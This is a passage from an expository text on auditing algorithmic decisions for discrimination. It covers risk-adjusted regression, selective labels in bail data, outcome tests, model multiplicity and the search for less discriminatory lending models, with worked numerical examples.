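The first row leaves out debt, which is a relevant factor. Even without the landline rule, an auditor who ignored debt would blame the lender for the original 40-point gap, which debt fully explains. The last two rows control for an irrelevant factor. They show no gap, although the landline rule excludes 40% of B's low-debt applicants and only 10% of A's. The useful comparison is among applicants with equal debt, and it shows a 30-point gap that risk cannot justify.

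Leaving out debt can also hide discrimination. If 60 people in A and 90 in B had low debt, the lender would accept 54 from each group, and the overall gap would disappear even though the 30-point gap among low-debt applicants remained. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues more generally that tests based only on selection rates often flag the wrong practices and miss others.

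The opposite mistake, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias, is to control for something irrelevant to the decision's purpose and so explain away a real disparity. Ayres's example was *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a company's rule that only employees with a high-school diploma could be promoted. The diploma had little relation to job performance, and far fewer Black employees had one. In a simple model of the case from *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 70% of white and 30% of Black employees have diplomas. If half of the diploma holders in each group are promoted, the promotion rates are 35% and 15%. Controlling for the diploma reduces this 20-point gap to zero.

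Controlling for everything, which critics call a kitchen-sink regression, is easier to justify when the auditor wants to know whether race itself influenced a decision. But it can still fail even then. If a bank refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods because of the race of the people who lived there, an auditor who controlled for neighbourhood would miss the discrimination.

### Risk-adjusted regression

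The landline was easy to classify because it had no connection with default. Most real features have some connection, so an auditor will be partly wrong whether they include or exclude a feature such as postcode. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) proposes counting each feature only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. The method, called risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

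First, the auditor uses all the available information, including the protected attribute, to estimate each person's risk. The landline would get no weight here. Next, the auditor fits a model of the decision in which the only control is that estimate:

log odds of the decision = θ · S + g(estimated risk)

The function g lets decisions depend on risk in a flexible way. Among equally risky people, the odds of the decision are e^θ times as high for the group S = 1 as for the other group.

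The third step tests how much unrecorded information could have distorted the result. The auditor assumes a hidden yes-or-no factor that raises both a person's risk and the odds of the decision, and that may be more common in one group. The auditor then varies the factor's strength and frequency to find the smallest and largest disparity consistent with it. The later version of the method replaces this factor with a limit on the average error in the risk estimates.

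Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. An officer may frisk someone for a weapon to stay safe, so the decision has a clear purpose. Officers also recorded whether they found a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

| Controls | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
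|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The risk-adjusted disparity is larger than the raw one because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to carry a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians). The kitchen-sink regression shrinks the disparity because it controls for items such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but barely predict weapons. The disparity would remain even if a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of carrying a weapon. To check that this was a demanding test, Jung and colleagues deleted twenty recorded reasons for stops from a simulated dataset, and the resulting range still contained the true disparity.

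Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found a similar pattern in more recent data in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*. In about 1.5 million stops across California in 2022, officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk.

### What the method assumes

Risk-adjusted regression treats risk as the only legitimate reason for the decision. If a frisk near a school did more good than one elsewhere, people with equal risk would not have to be treated equally. Controlling for location accounts for some reasons of this kind, but it can reintroduce included-variable bias. The recorded outcomes also have to be accurate, because label bias would bias the risk estimates.

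The estimates come from people whom officers frisked, since nobody knows what the others were carrying. Jung and colleagues therefore assume at first that frisked and unfrisked people with the same recorded features were equally risky. The result depended more on this assumption when they split the city by the racial make-up of stops. In the precincts where nearly everyone stopped was non-white, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in estimated risk could reverse the result. That error is almost half the average risk of a stopped Black pedestrian.

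The analysis also covers only people whom officers had already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, warn that if bias affected who entered the records, estimates of later discrimination can be drastically too low. A team that included Gaebler, Shroff and Goel, who helped develop risk-adjusted regression, had argued that such concerns "may be misplaced".

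When the first step uses S, risk-adjusted regression can show a disparity even if the lender applies the same debt limit to everyone. The artificial lender described earlier has applicants whose real risk is 2X + 3S, where X is debt. If it refuses everyone with a debt above 1.5, it will refuse a member of S = 0 with a debt of 2.5 but accept a member of S = 1 with a debt of 1, although both have a risk of 5. Risk-adjusted regression would show that the lender disfavours S = 0. If the auditor left S out of the risk estimate, the regression would show no disparity. Jung and colleagues include protected attributes because leaving out gender would overstate women's risk of reoffending. An auditor who thinks it wrong to hold a group's average risk against its members has a reason to report both versions.

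A single average can also hide differences across risk levels. In New York, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the auditor weights each risk level.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Selective labels, which leave out the outcomes of everyone the lender refused, can distort both the model and its audit. Suppose each group has 100 people with high debt, half of whom have permanent jobs. Branch managers ask about this but don't record it. People with permanent jobs default 10% of the time and the rest 50%, so the true default rate is 30% in both groups. The managers accept everyone in group A but only those with permanent jobs in group B.

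The records now contain 30 defaults among 100 loans in A and 5 among 50 in B. A model that could infer the group from its features would predict a default rate for B one third of that for A, because the managers held B to a stricter standard. An auditor who estimated risk from the same records would put the risk for the refused members of B at 10% when it is really 50%. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) shows that past discrimination against a group can in this way produce an algorithm that favors that group, though the paper stresses that biased data can still produce biased algorithms. If the managers had screened A more strictly, the error would favor A instead.

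Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, found a way to measure discrimination despite the missing outcomes. They studied New York City's bail decisions, where misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. Their measure compares white and Black defendants who would behave in the same way if released:

Δ = (T_w − T_b)(1 − μ) + (F_w − F_b)μ

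T is the share the algorithm would release among defendants who would not commit misconduct if released, and F is the share it would release among those who would. The subscripts stand for white and Black defendants, and μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. These quantities are difficult to measure because detained defendants have no chance to commit misconduct.

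Arnold and colleagues show that only four numbers are missing, two for each race. These are the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and the share who would both commit misconduct and be released by the algorithm. All four could be measured directly if some judge released everybody. No judge does, but courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that misconduct among released defendants is 24% for judges who release 70% of people, 27% for those who release 80%, and 30% for those who release 90%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 33%, which estimates the misconduct rate among all defendants.

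They applied this to 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Their algorithm predicted misconduct from current charges and criminal history, without race, ethnicity or gender. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, it would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about three quarters of the total gap of 10.4 points. A simpler model, similar to a widely used risk tool, gave a difference of 6.7 points.

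Most of the 7.9 points comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. We calculate from the published estimates that the algorithm would release about 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This makes the finding harder to describe as innocent people losing their freedom because of race, though it is still unequal treatment of people who would behave alike.

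Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points. In Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, a linear model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut that model's squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the disparity. This result may partly reflect New York's high release rate, which leaves far fewer outcomes to estimate than a bank would have if it refused most applicants.

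The design requires that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and that enough of them release nearly everyone for the extrapolation to be reliable. It also treats arrests as an accurate record of misconduct, so biased policing could distort both the predictions and the measure. A lender could use the same approach if it assigned applications to loan officers at random. It could also accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which costs money but replaces the extrapolation with direct evidence.

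### Why success rates and error rates can mislead

Gary Becker proposed a seemingly simpler test in 1993. If a bank demands more of Black applicants, the Black borrowers it accepts should repay more often than the white ones. This test can mislead because a double standard concerns the least qualified person the bank accepts in each group, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone accepted. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

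Jung and colleagues give an example in which white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a bank accepts everyone whose chance is above 90%, its white borrowers will repay at a rate of 95% and its Black borrowers at a rate of 99%. Becker's test will then wrongly suggest that the bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard.

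The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose half the white applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 65% chance, and the bank accepts them all. Black applicants have either an 80% or a 70% chance, and the bank accepts only those with an 80% chance. Borrowers in both groups repay 80% of the time, yet the bank has refused Black applicants who were more likely to repay than some of the white applicants it accepted.

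Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found signs of the problem in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Their alternative, the threshold test, estimates each group's distribution of risk and the threshold officers apply to that group. Jung and colleagues object that its results depend partly on assumptions built into the model and that using it takes considerable statistical knowledge.

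Error rates have the same weakness, and Grossman and colleagues argue that it undermines Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's measure. For example, the original debt lender, before the landline rule, has a risk-adjusted disparity of zero because it treats everyone with the same debt alike. But it refuses a much larger share of the people in B who would have repaid, and Δ is 38 percentage points. The lender could remove that gap only by treating people with equal risk differently or by finding better information.

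Arnold and colleagues look beyond recorded risk because the records may reflect discrimination. If police and prosecutors were harsher towards Black defendants, those defendants will have more convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. An audit that relies on the convictions may then make the harsher treatment look justified.

A risk-adjusted disparity seems to be better evidence of a double standard than a gap in error rates, if the auditor has good records. The gap is still worth reporting because it shows who is harmed by the lender's lack of information. In the debt example, a feature that identified the people in B who would have repaid would help both them and the lender.

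### What an audit must report

- The outcome used to judge whether a decision was justified, who recorded it, and how the record might be wrong for one group in particular.
- Every control, with the reason it bears on the purpose of the decision. The audit should give the gap with no controls, with estimated risk alone and with all controls, and state whether the risk estimate uses the protected attribute.
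- The number of people in each group whose outcome is missing, and the assumption that fills the hole. Methods for this are still developing: *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what selectively observed outcomes can establish about the fairness and accuracy an algorithm could achieve.
- The uncertainty, both from chance and from unrecorded factors. With only 40 low-debt applicants from group B, the landline lender's 30-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 47 points. The audit should also say how strong a hidden factor would have to be to erase the gap, and whether the gap has the same direction at every level of risk.

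## How ties among equally accurate models are broken

An audit measures the disparity of the one model a lender uses. Often the lender could have built another that predicts equally well but accepts different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish two forms of it in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). Equally accurate models can make different predictions, or make the same predictions in different ways. As an example of the second, they cite two credit-scoring models that agreed in every case, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

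### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Developers can only approximate the best possible score, and they compare models on a limited number of test cases. Suppose two models would be equally accurate in the long run but disagree about 10% of 10,000 test cases. Chance can easily make their measured accuracy differ by 0.6 percentage points, so a smaller difference is a poor reason to choose one over the other.

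Black and colleagues argue that flexible models such as neural networks can come closer to the best score on average, while each individual model depends more on chance details of its training. A more accurate algorithm can therefore produce models that disagree more with one another.

The Rashomon set is a formal way to describe the models that remain in contention:

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

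The Rashomon set contains every model h in H for which L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε, where H is the kind of model under consideration, L(h) is the share of cases that h gets wrong, h* is the best model in H, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in H that is wrong in at most 21%. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001.

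Models in this set can disagree a great deal. When two models give different yes-or-no answers for the same person, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree on therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2L(h*) + ε if one of them is the best model. As Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, a 10% error rate for the best model leaves room for disagreement on 20% of people, and a 25% error rate leaves room for disagreement on half.

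### A tie between two sets of applicants

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants and enough money for 100 loans. The applicants fall into two cells, and everyone in a cell has the same features.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group A | 20 | 80 |
| Members of group B | 80 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |

If the lender approves cell 1 and refuses cell 2, it is right about the 50 people in cell 1 who repay and the 50 in cell 2 who would have defaulted, so its accuracy is 50%. Approving cell 2 instead gives the same accuracy and the same profit, so the objective function ranks the two choices equally. But the first choice accepts 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and the second does the reverse.

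Real records rarely contain an exact tie, which can make an arbitrary choice look well founded. Suppose the true repayment rate is 50% in both cells, and the lender estimates it from 100 past loans in each. The two cells will show equal numbers of repayments in only about 6% of such samples. In the other 94%, one cell will look better by chance, with both cells equally likely to come out ahead. A developer who picks the better-looking cell is in effect choosing at random without noticing.

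### A tie inside a model

Two features can also tie. Suppose the lender trains a model on records from one branch. M is 1 for people who missed a payment last year, and E is 1 for people who live in the east of the city, where most residents belong to the group S = 1. A missed payment adds 1 to a person's risk, and address adds nothing. At this branch, however, everyone who missed a payment lives in the east and nobody else does, so M and E are equal in every record. The model is

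score = w₁M + w₂E

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these records equally well, including 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 5 and −4.

Developers usually add a penalty for large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. A ridge penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². Among pairs that add up to 1, it is smallest when both weights are one half. (It also shrinks their sum slightly below 1, which we can ignore if the penalty is small.) A lasso penalty is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|. It rules out pairs like 5 and −4 but is the same for every pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

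With lasso, the outcome therefore depends on the solver, the procedure that searches for the weights. Coordinate descent, a common solver, adjusts one weight at a time. If it starts from zero, it gives all the weight to whichever column comes first in the file, because adding weight to the other column then brings no further improvement.

Gradient descent without a penalty adjusts both weights by equal amounts here because the columns are identical, so any difference between the starting weights persists. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and a different random start would give a different split. The split can also depend on how a column is coded. If someone records the east of the city as 2 instead of 1 and doesn't rescale the column, ridge attributes four-fifths of the effect to address.

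These choices matter once the lender uses the model across the whole city. Suppose 20% of each group missed a payment, and within each group missed payments are unrelated to address. Suppose also that 70% of the group with S = 1 lives in the east, compared with 10% of the group with S = 0.

| Weights on M and E | Score for a missed payment, lives elsewhere | Score for no missed payment, lives in the east | Gap in average score | Squared error above noise |
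|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

The last model penalises people for living in the east and ignores missed payments everywhere else. Held-out cases from the original branch could not have revealed this, because M and E coincide in those cases too. The developer needs either records from another branch or a reason to trust one feature over the other.

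### What breaks ties by default

If the developer does not choose deliberately, some detail of the software or the data will settle the matter.

| Default tie-breaker | How it works | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Sets the starting weights and the order of the training cases | No predictable direction, but one draw affects everyone the model scores |
| Data split | Determines which past cases the model learns from | No predictable direction, but results vary more for small groups |
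| Penalty | Ridge spreads weight over similar features, and lasso often keeps only one | Ridge gives proxies a share, and lasso may keep the proxy or drop it |
| Preference for simple rules | Treats people alike if they differ only in features the rule ignores | Against people whose strengths lie in the ignored features |
| Feature order | Some solvers give weight to the first of two equivalent columns | Towards whichever feature the developer listed first |
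| Rounding at the threshold | Turns small differences in score into ties or refusals | Against the group with more people just short of acceptance |

The seed also affects predictions outside invented examples. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines medical models and concludes that relying on any single one exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed.

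Predictions for small groups depend more on how the data are split, because the model has fewer of their records to learn from. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and a group of applicants has a true risk of 15%. If the lender estimates that risk from 50 past loans, the estimate will exceed 20% about 12% of the time. With 500 loans, it will do so about 0.1% of the time. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, report a consistent earlier finding by Watson-Daniels and colleagues that predictions vary most across good models for people near the decision threshold, and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

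Rounding scores can change who gets a loan. Suppose a lender breaks even at a default risk of 0.20, refuses everyone at or above that figure, and rounds scores to two decimal places. It will refuse an applicant with a score of 0.196, which rounds to 0.20, even though it would expect to make money on the loan. If the lender can make only a few loans and many applicants have equal scores, the software may take people in the order of the file. When that is the order in which they applied, the rule favours people who were able to apply early.

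Models with nearly equal accuracy can treat a group very differently. Langlade and colleagues searched for the models most and least favourable to a protected group and found a wide range within 1% of the best training accuracy, though some of that range might disappear on new cases. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports an "immense fairness difference" between models picked at random from the Rashomon set and the fairest models in it. A developer who considers only accuracy is therefore unlikely to end up with one of the fairest.

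### How a solver can amplify a bias

A solver may also systematically favour one outcome. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) defines bias amplification as the share of cases in which a model predicts an outcome minus the share in which it occurs. If 50% of borrowers default and the model predicts default for 60%, the amplification is 10 percentage points. This measures how much a model overpredicts an outcome, rather than a gap between social groups.

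Some amplification is unavoidable for a model that maximises accuracy. Suppose 75% of people repay, and the only feature is a test score that averages half a standard deviation higher among people who repay than among those who don't. By the paper's formula, the most accurate rule predicts repayment for about 99% of people, because the score is seldom informative enough to outweigh the high repayment rate.

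The other kind comes from training. Leino and colleagues found that gradient descent gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when training data are scarce. If most of the weak features point towards the same outcome, the excess weights add up and the model predicts that outcome too often. In one artificial dataset, the two outcomes were equally common, but almost all of about 1,000 weak features pointed towards one of them. The model overpredicted that outcome by 24.1 points. The bias shrank as the training data grew. Another method of fitting the same type of model produced less bias, and in fewer settings.

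Leino and colleagues reduced the bias by removing weak features when doing so did not increase the error on the training data. A neural network that predicted whether people in photographs had been labelled "attractive" overpredicted the label by 7.7 points. Removing features cut this to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. In a prostate dataset, the bias fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points, and accuracy rose from little better than chance to 90.2%. But in a colon dataset, removing features hardly helped, and a lasso penalty raised the bias from 23.1 to 35.5 points while improving accuracy.

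In the successful cases, the less biased model was also more accurate, so there was no real tie. Default training had failed to find that model. The study did not measure gaps between social groups. A lender's model with this bias would produce a group disparity if the features it overweighted were more common in one group, as with the many weak shopping signals described earlier.

### Whether simple rules are less fair

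When two models predict about equally well, developers often prefer the simpler one because people can understand and check it. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue that this preference has a drawback. In their model, an applicant's quality depends on features and not on group, but members of a disadvantaged group are less likely to have the features associated with high quality. A simple rule ignores some features and gives the same average score to everyone who matches on the rest.

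Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose that 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged applicants differ only in their essays, and that 60 of the advantaged and 30 of the disadvantaged wrote strong ones. The college admits 100 applicants and wants as many of them as possible to have written strong essays.

| Rule | Share of those admitted with strong essays | Share of those admitted from the disadvantaged group |
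|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 45% | 50% |
| Ignore essays and use group membership | 60% | 0% |
| Read only disadvantaged applicants' essays | 55% | 59% |
| Read everyone's essays | 90% | 36% |

The second row illustrates one of their results. A college that cares only about accuracy has a reason to use group membership against the disadvantaged group only if it ignores essays, because group membership then helps to predict quality.

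The third row illustrates the other result, that for every simple rule there is a more complex one that improves both the quality of the intake and the disadvantaged group's share. Here the college first admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then fills the remaining places by lot. But complexity alone does not help the disadvantaged group. In the last row, the college reads everyone's essays, which doubles the quality of the intake but lowers the group's share. The rule that improves both also treats the groups differently, which may be unlawful if they differ by race or sex. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the groups could instead differ by something like geographic disadvantage, which colleges openly take into account.

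Later evidence is mixed. Langlade and colleagues found that limiting a model's size narrows the available combinations of accuracy and fairness, and may harm some groups more than others. But one of their small credit-scoring models visibly adds two points to a woman's risk score, a penalty that could go unnoticed among the thousands of weights in a large model.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares a simple and a complex model for predicting which people leaving prison in Catalonia would return within five years for a new crime. The simple model, a scoring system with whole-number weights, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates among people who reoffend and people who don't) of 70.0%. The complex model, which combines many decision trees, had a balanced accuracy of 70.7%. The largest difference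 between groups in the rate of false alarms was 2.5 percentage points for the simple model and 11.4 for the complex one. This is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, which guarantees only that some more complex rule is better, not that the one a developer trains will be.

### How much individual decisions vary

Singh and Castillo also measured how often good models disagree about the same person. They studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, using records of 17,542 releases. They assembled 78 models whose training error was within one percentage point of the best they found, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

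Two models drawn at random from this pool agreed about a random person 91% of the time. Nearly 70% of people got the same answer from all 78 models, although the models' weights differed widely. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

This is far more agreement than the error rates guarantee, because the models in Catalonia mostly made mistakes about the same people. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone. With 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time, agreement could fall to about 55%.

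The figures may understate the problem. Singh and Castillo kept only models whose error rates differed little between groups, and they required every sign of rehabilitation to lower a person's predicted risk or leave it unchanged. Both conditions exclude models that might have disagreed more. Earlier studies that selected models on accuracy alone often found substantial disagreement. The remaining 30% also amounts to more than 560 people released in a single year whose classification depended on the choice of model.

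Credit scores appear to vary too. Black and colleagues cite an older study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. They attribute much of this variation to multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus have similar information and aims. Multiplicity explains less of the variation if the bureaus hold different records about the same person.

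### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

In the earlier tie between two cells, the software happened to pick cell 2. If a member of group B in cell 1 would have repaid, does that applicant have a complaint against the lender?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects. An algorithm is a rule, so calling its decision arbitrary most plausibly means that the rule serves the lender's own aims poorly. But a lender has no duty to applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently. Some refusals do wrong people, for example when an employer ignores the criteria it advertised or rejects someone because of race, but the wrong lies in the broken commitment or the racial reason rather than the arbitrariness. In an exact tie, a complaint of arbitrariness is weaker still, because no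 other choice would have served the lender better.

Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when many organisations use the same rule. If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten, but that rises to half of all applicants if the employers use the same software with the same cut-off. Being shut out of a whole sector can seriously damage someone's life, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't have one. Competing products may not prevent this if their developers train them on the same data.

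*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, 2026) examined 4 million applications by 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Rejections therefore cluster on the same people, but some of these people may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many of the rejections were arbitrary.

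Black and colleagues disagree with Creel and Hellman about the isolated case. They argue that accuracy can't justify using a model that rejects an applicant if an equally accurate model would have accepted them. They point out that US credit laws require lenders to explain refusals whether or not another lender would approve the applicant. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations have other uses, such as exposing forbidden reasons, correcting errors in the records and showing people how to improve their chances.

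Creel and Hellman seem right about the single applicant, who has no better claim to the loan than someone in the other cell. But once the lender knows that one option accepts 80% of group B and the other 20%, it can't defend either by saying that the software picked it. The legal scholar Pauline Kim has argued that nobody is entitled to have an employer use a particular model when several are equally accurate. If so, people who lose out when an organisation deliberately picks the less unequal model have no grounds for complaint.

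### Lotteries and averages

Black and colleagues distinguish an arbitrary choice, which nobody considered, from a random one, which someone deliberately left to chance. A lender could draw a model at random for each applicant. Creel and Hellman favour this because no applicant would then face the same model at every lender. The lender loses little if the models really are equally good.

The gap between the groups depends heavily on how the lender draws lots. If it tosses one coin to choose between cell 1 and cell 2, each group has the same chance before the toss, but the gap is always 60 points. If it instead draws 100 names from all 200 applicants, the expected gap is zero and the actual gap will usually be below 14 points.

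Lotteries have other drawbacks. A refused applicant could reapply until a favourable model comes up, unless the lender records the first draw. Many people also dislike leaving serious decisions to chance, and Singh and Castillo cite *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) on this point. For hiring and lending, Black and colleagues suggest that each firm could draw one model at random and use it for everybody. Applicants would get consistent answers from each firm, and someone refused by one firm could still be accepted by another.

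The main alternative is to combine many models by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. Black and colleagues think this suits governments, which have a special duty to be consistent. Combining models reduces the influence of any one random seed or data split, but it makes decisions harder to explain. If every firm adopted the same majority vote, the same people would again be refused everywhere.

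Averaging the models also doesn't resolve either of the lender's ties. The average score is still 0.5 in both cells. If half the models put all their weight on missed payments and the other half put it all on living in the east, the average puts half its weight on each, so it still uses the proxy.

Combining only a few models can also give unstable decisions. Suppose 60% of all good models would accept an applicant. Two separate panels of five models, each deciding by majority, would disagree about this person 43% of the time. With 101 models in each panel, they would disagree about 4% of the time. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) proposes sending unstable cases to a human expert. In the paper's tests, combining models substantially reduced the number of unreviewed errors and moderately increased the number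 of cases sent to experts. However, experts cost money, and models that all make the same mistake won't trigger a review.

Haghighat and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between models. Their method uses held-out cases to identify which model is less accurate where the two disagree, then corrects that model. In their experiments, this reduced disagreement while accuracy remained competitive. The method can't resolve an exact tie, where both models are equally accurate on the held-out cases they disagree about.

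Singh and Castillo propose resolving doubt in favour of the person the decision would harm, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. Compared with the single simple model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.6%.

Part of that success may come from the training data, which left out people who had recently been released and stayed out of prison. That omission probably made the models overestimate risk. The result also depends on the number of models in the pool, because adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it. And the policy doesn't suit a lender with money for only 100 loans, because more than 100 applicants may qualify on their lowest scores.

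Black and colleagues recommend writing down, before using any of these methods, what a model must do besides predict accurately and why, then discarding models that fall short. A lender that required similar acceptance rates would reject both of the original options and draw 50 names from each cell. It would make the same expected profit, and members of both groups would have the same overall chance of a loan.

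## Searching for an equally accurate model with less disparity

A lender whose applicants fall into two cells can see every option it has, but one with hundreds of features has to search for a better model by building more models. It is looking for a less discriminatory alternative, a decision rule that serves the same purpose as well as the current one but with a smaller disparity. US disparate-impact law can make a firm liable for not adopting an available alternative, so most research on such searches concerns American lenders.

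The lender first decides how accurate a model must be for its purpose. It then generates candidates that are accurate enough, compares their selection-rate gaps, and checks the one with the smallest gap on data not used in the search. Finally, it decides whether to keep searching.

### Fixing the required accuracy

A lender that sets the standard after seeing the candidate models can set it just high enough to exclude any it would rather not adopt. The standard should also reflect what mistakes cost. Suppose again that the lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a defaulted one. A model with ten fewer wrongful refusals and ten more bad loans is just as accurate as the current one but leaves the lender 30,000 worse off. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) therefore requires that, compared with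 the current model, an alternative must not refuse a larger share of the people who would repay or accept a larger share of those who would default.

The lender may also allow a small loss of accuracy, which greatly widens the choice. Suppose that 200 applicants are borderline, and that changing the decision on any one of them lowers accuracy by the same small amount. If the lender tolerates up to four changes, about 66 million sets of decisions qualify. If it tolerates five, about 2.6 billion do. But 98% of the 66 million use all four changes, because there are far more ways to choose four people than three or fewer. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* proves a general version of this result for large datasets. A lender that sets a tolerance can therefore expect most of the qualifying models to lose about as much accuracy as it allows.

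### Generating candidates

The simplest method is to retrain the same kind of model with new random seeds or new random samples of the training data. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried this on Adult, a public income dataset. They trained up to 100 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), kept the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on a second set of data, and measured it on a third. They repeated this process 2,000 times. On average, the gap shrank as they trained more forests, and the chosen model was no less useful to the firm.

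Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on income, employment and mortgage data. Among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, the spread between the largest and smallest selection-rate gaps was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. These are the extremes among thousands of models, so a lender that starts with a typical model can reduce its gap by only part of that spread. For random forests on the mortgage data, however, choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

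Developers can get more varied candidate models by dropping features or changing settings, such as the maximum depth of decision trees. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different families of models early on, as they did with US mortgage data from 2021. They call this a horizontal search, and say it takes few resources and complements adjusting the settings within one family.

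A developer can also tell the algorithm to minimise the gap directly. If f₀ is the current model, Gillis and colleagues solve this problem:

minimise gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε₂

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share refused among people who would repay. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share accepted among people who would default. The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are normally zero. The problem is difficult because a small change in a weight doesn't change the number of mistakes unless it changes the decision about someone. Many fairness methods replace these counts with smooth approximations to avoid this, but the approximations can miss a better model.

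Gillis and colleagues keep the exact counts and search only linear models. Their solver returns the best model it finds and a lower limit on the gap of any linear model that meets both conditions. If the model's gap equals that limit, no such model has a smaller gap on those data. The solver proved this in 14 of 18 trials, often within minutes. A lender could use such a proof to defend its current model, although a non-linear model or one with other features might still have a smaller gap.

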